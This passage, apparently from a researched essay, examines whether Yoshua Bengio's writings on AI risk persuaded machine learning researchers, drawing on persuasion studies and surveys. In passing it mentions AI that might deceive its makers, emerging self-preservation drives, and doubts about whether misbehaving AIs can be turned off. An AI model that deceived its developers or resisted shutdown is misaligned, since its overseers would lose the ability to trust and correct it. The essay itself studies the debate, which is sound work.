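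His tone towards those who disagree is also harsher. In August 2023 he asked both sides to examine the emotions behind their certainty. In 2024 he still calls LeCun "my friend", but he dismisses many opposing arguments as intuitions and points to his opponents' financial interests. That may be fair to a company's lobbyists, but it would not persuade an academic who has no financial interest and thinks AGI is far away.

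When Bengio addressed the UN Security Council on uncontrolled AI, he told it that the moment was "far bigger than any personal, commercial, or national interest" and said, "We must act now." The August post had warned against overconfident statements, but a short speech to diplomats leaves little room to include a doubter's replies.

### Earlier attempts to reach researchers

On Slate Star Codex in 2015, a year before his FAQ, Alexander recalled that when he became interested in AI risk around 2007, people told him to come back when somebody other than "random Internet crackpots" believed in it. After Gates, Hawking and Musk spoke up, people said that real experts still didn't, so he collected the opinions of AI researchers who were worried. Krakovna's *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (2015) quotes his rules for choosing them: they had to be full professors at good universities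 with many highly cited papers, or respected scientists at large companies.

Alexander's list can refute the claim that no expert is worried, but it can't show how many are, because he chose people for their prestige and views rather than taking a sample. The list also gives researchers a reason to look at the arguments but doesn't include them. Bengio's FAQ gives researchers a reason to look, because of his standing, and also explains the arguments.

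John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had already used a format close to Bengio's in "Frequent arguments about alignment" (2021), a short dialogue between a sceptic and an advocate of alignment research. In June 2023, the month of Bengio's FAQ, Hendrycks and two colleagues published "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks", which ends with a list of frequently asked questions. Like Bengio's FAQ, the list covers whether people could wait until AI is more capable, whether they could switch it off, whether the subject draws attention from present harms, and whether slowing AI down would require mass surveillance. Others were therefore also answering these objections for a technical audience, though few of them had recently held the objections themselves, as Bengio had.

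### What researchers liked to read

Gates (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, reports a pilot study with Collin Burns. They asked roughly 28 researchers, picked at random from authors at three large machine learning conferences in 2021, to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. The assigned reading took about three and a half hours. The researchers then rated each item from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was.

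The researchers preferred technical material by machine learning researchers. Essays by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ranked highest, followed by a talk by Gates on interviews with researchers and an article by the language researcher Sam Bowman. Schulman's dialogue and an essay by Russell came next. The two pieces that argued most directly that AI poses an existential risk, by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, ranked last, though both were popular among people already concerned about AI. In their comments, the researchers asked for empirical evidence and disliked philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

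The top of the ranking is uncertain. Steinhardt's average for being liked was 5.7 and Gates's was 5.4, and one reader calculated that a gap of that size would appear by chance about 29 per cent of the time. Everyone also read the items in the same order. The researchers could see who had written each item, so they may have been rating the author's reputation along with the text.

If the results hold more widely, Bengio's 2023 FAQ had some advantages with researchers. He had a strong reputation, and he discussed training methods and known failures. But he also wrote about extinction, relied on imagined scenarios and reported hardly any experiments. The 2024 essay is better supported by evidence but more political. Gates and Burns also measured only what the researchers thought of each text, and a reader asked how far each one had shifted the researchers' views on existential risk. Readers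 might like an essay precisely because they can accept it without changing their views much.

### What researchers knew and believed

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, about 10 per cent of the 1,090 contacted. Field drew up nine statements from objections raised in Gates's 42 interviews with AI experts. Several match questions in Bengio's 2023 FAQ, so the answers give some idea of how common those doubts are. The table shows average answers on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

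| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | Who says it in the 2023 FAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 | Doubter, Q1 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 | Doubter, Q13 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | Doubter, Q15 |
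| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | Doubter, Q22 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 | Bengio, A13 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 | Bengio, throughout |

Bengio's doubters were a large minority on every point. But 77 per cent and 43 per cent add up to 120, so if everyone rated both statements, at least a fifth of the respondents thought both that researchers should be concerned and that people overstate the risk. These respondents might accept Bengio's case for research and reject his case for treaties. Every average in the column for safety researchers is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests that only seven people supplied those figures, so they are very uncertain.

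Field also asked how well people knew certain terms. The results show that 21 per cent knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well, though Field writes in the abstract that only 21 per cent had heard of it. Another 16 per cent knew a little about it, and the remaining 63 per cent had at most heard the term. The alignment problem was better known, at 47 per cent. Only 8 per cent knew Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition, so Bengio's decision to leave it out suited this audience.

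People who knew the terms tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn an AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But people who already worry about AI may also be more likely to read about it, and safety researchers do so as part of their job. The link was also sometimes weak, with knowledge of instrumental convergence accounting for only about 5 per cent of the variation in whether people thought the risks were overstated.

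Unfamiliar terms are also common within machine learning. Of all respondents, 43 per cent had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in learning theory. Two of the most prominent people in this debate also don't fit Field's explanation. LeCun knew the argument about instrumental goals in 2019 and rejected it, and Bengio knew it but stayed calm for three more years.

### Whether reading changes minds

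Field then randomly assigned each participant one of four texts to read and had them rate the nine statements again. Three were warnings: an extract from the same essay by Russell that Gates and Burns had used, an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a dramatic forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. The fourth was a *Wired* article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Participants thought most highly of Russell's extract. In written comments, some complained of naive extrapolation from graphs, and one saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

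Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Hoes and Gilardi detected small shifts, but with thousands of participants. Field's result is evidence against the hope that a few pages will convert many researchers at once, but it provides little evidence about how a long text affects someone who reads it with interest and argues over it with colleagues for months.

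Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) describes how Alexander had tested a draft of his own FAQ. He assigned his blog's readers to one of five essays by the last digit of their date of birth. Four, including his FAQ, were about AI risk, and the fifth, on whether the universe is a simulation, was a placebo. Comparing results with the placebo group can separate the effect of an argument from the effect of having just read something. But Alexander's readers were not a sample of AI researchers, and many would have already read about AI risk on his blog.

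No study measuring the effect of either of Bengio's texts has turned up. The only evidence on whether he persuaded anyone is reactions, mostly from people who had already made up their minds. Readers on LessWrong welcomed his May 2023 post, but they were judging how useful it would be for convincing other people. One praised it for avoiding jargon and in-group references, and another hoped that Bengio and Hinton would draw some of their colleagues into safety research.

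LeCun does not appear to have replied directly to either text. In June 2023 he and Melanie Mitchell debated Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark in public, and Mitchell called the danger ungrounded speculation, arguing that earlier fears about AI had proved exaggerated. Bengio and LeCun still disagreed a year and many debates later, even though their friendship gave them an unusually good chance of persuading each other. This suggests that arguments alone may not be enough to bring experts together.

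Bengio didn't satisfy the critics who want more attention to present harms either. Futurism reports a complaint from the journalist Alex Reisner, who heard him speak at NeurIPS, the field's largest conference. Reisner said Bengio warned of AI that might deceive its makers or sway public opinion, but didn't mention the fake videos already in circulation or properly address the mental health problems linked to chatbots. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made a similar criticism of researchers in general in her keynote, "Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?" Bengio had said in both FAQs that present harms matter, but Reisner's complaint was about how little attention the talk gave them.

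Opinion in the field did change. When asked in autumn 2023 how researchers regarded existential risk, Bengio laughed and guessed that the share who paid attention to it had risen from 0.1 per cent to perhaps 5 per cent, and that most were still uncomfortable with the question. He didn't claim credit, and ChatGPT, the open letters of that spring and Hinton's warnings would all have contributed. AI Impacts' surveys ask researchers how probable the risk is, not whether they pay attention to it, and the mean answer rose only slightly between the 2023 and 2024 rounds. Bengio published his second text between those rounds, but AI companies also released several new generations of models, and the surveys used different samples.
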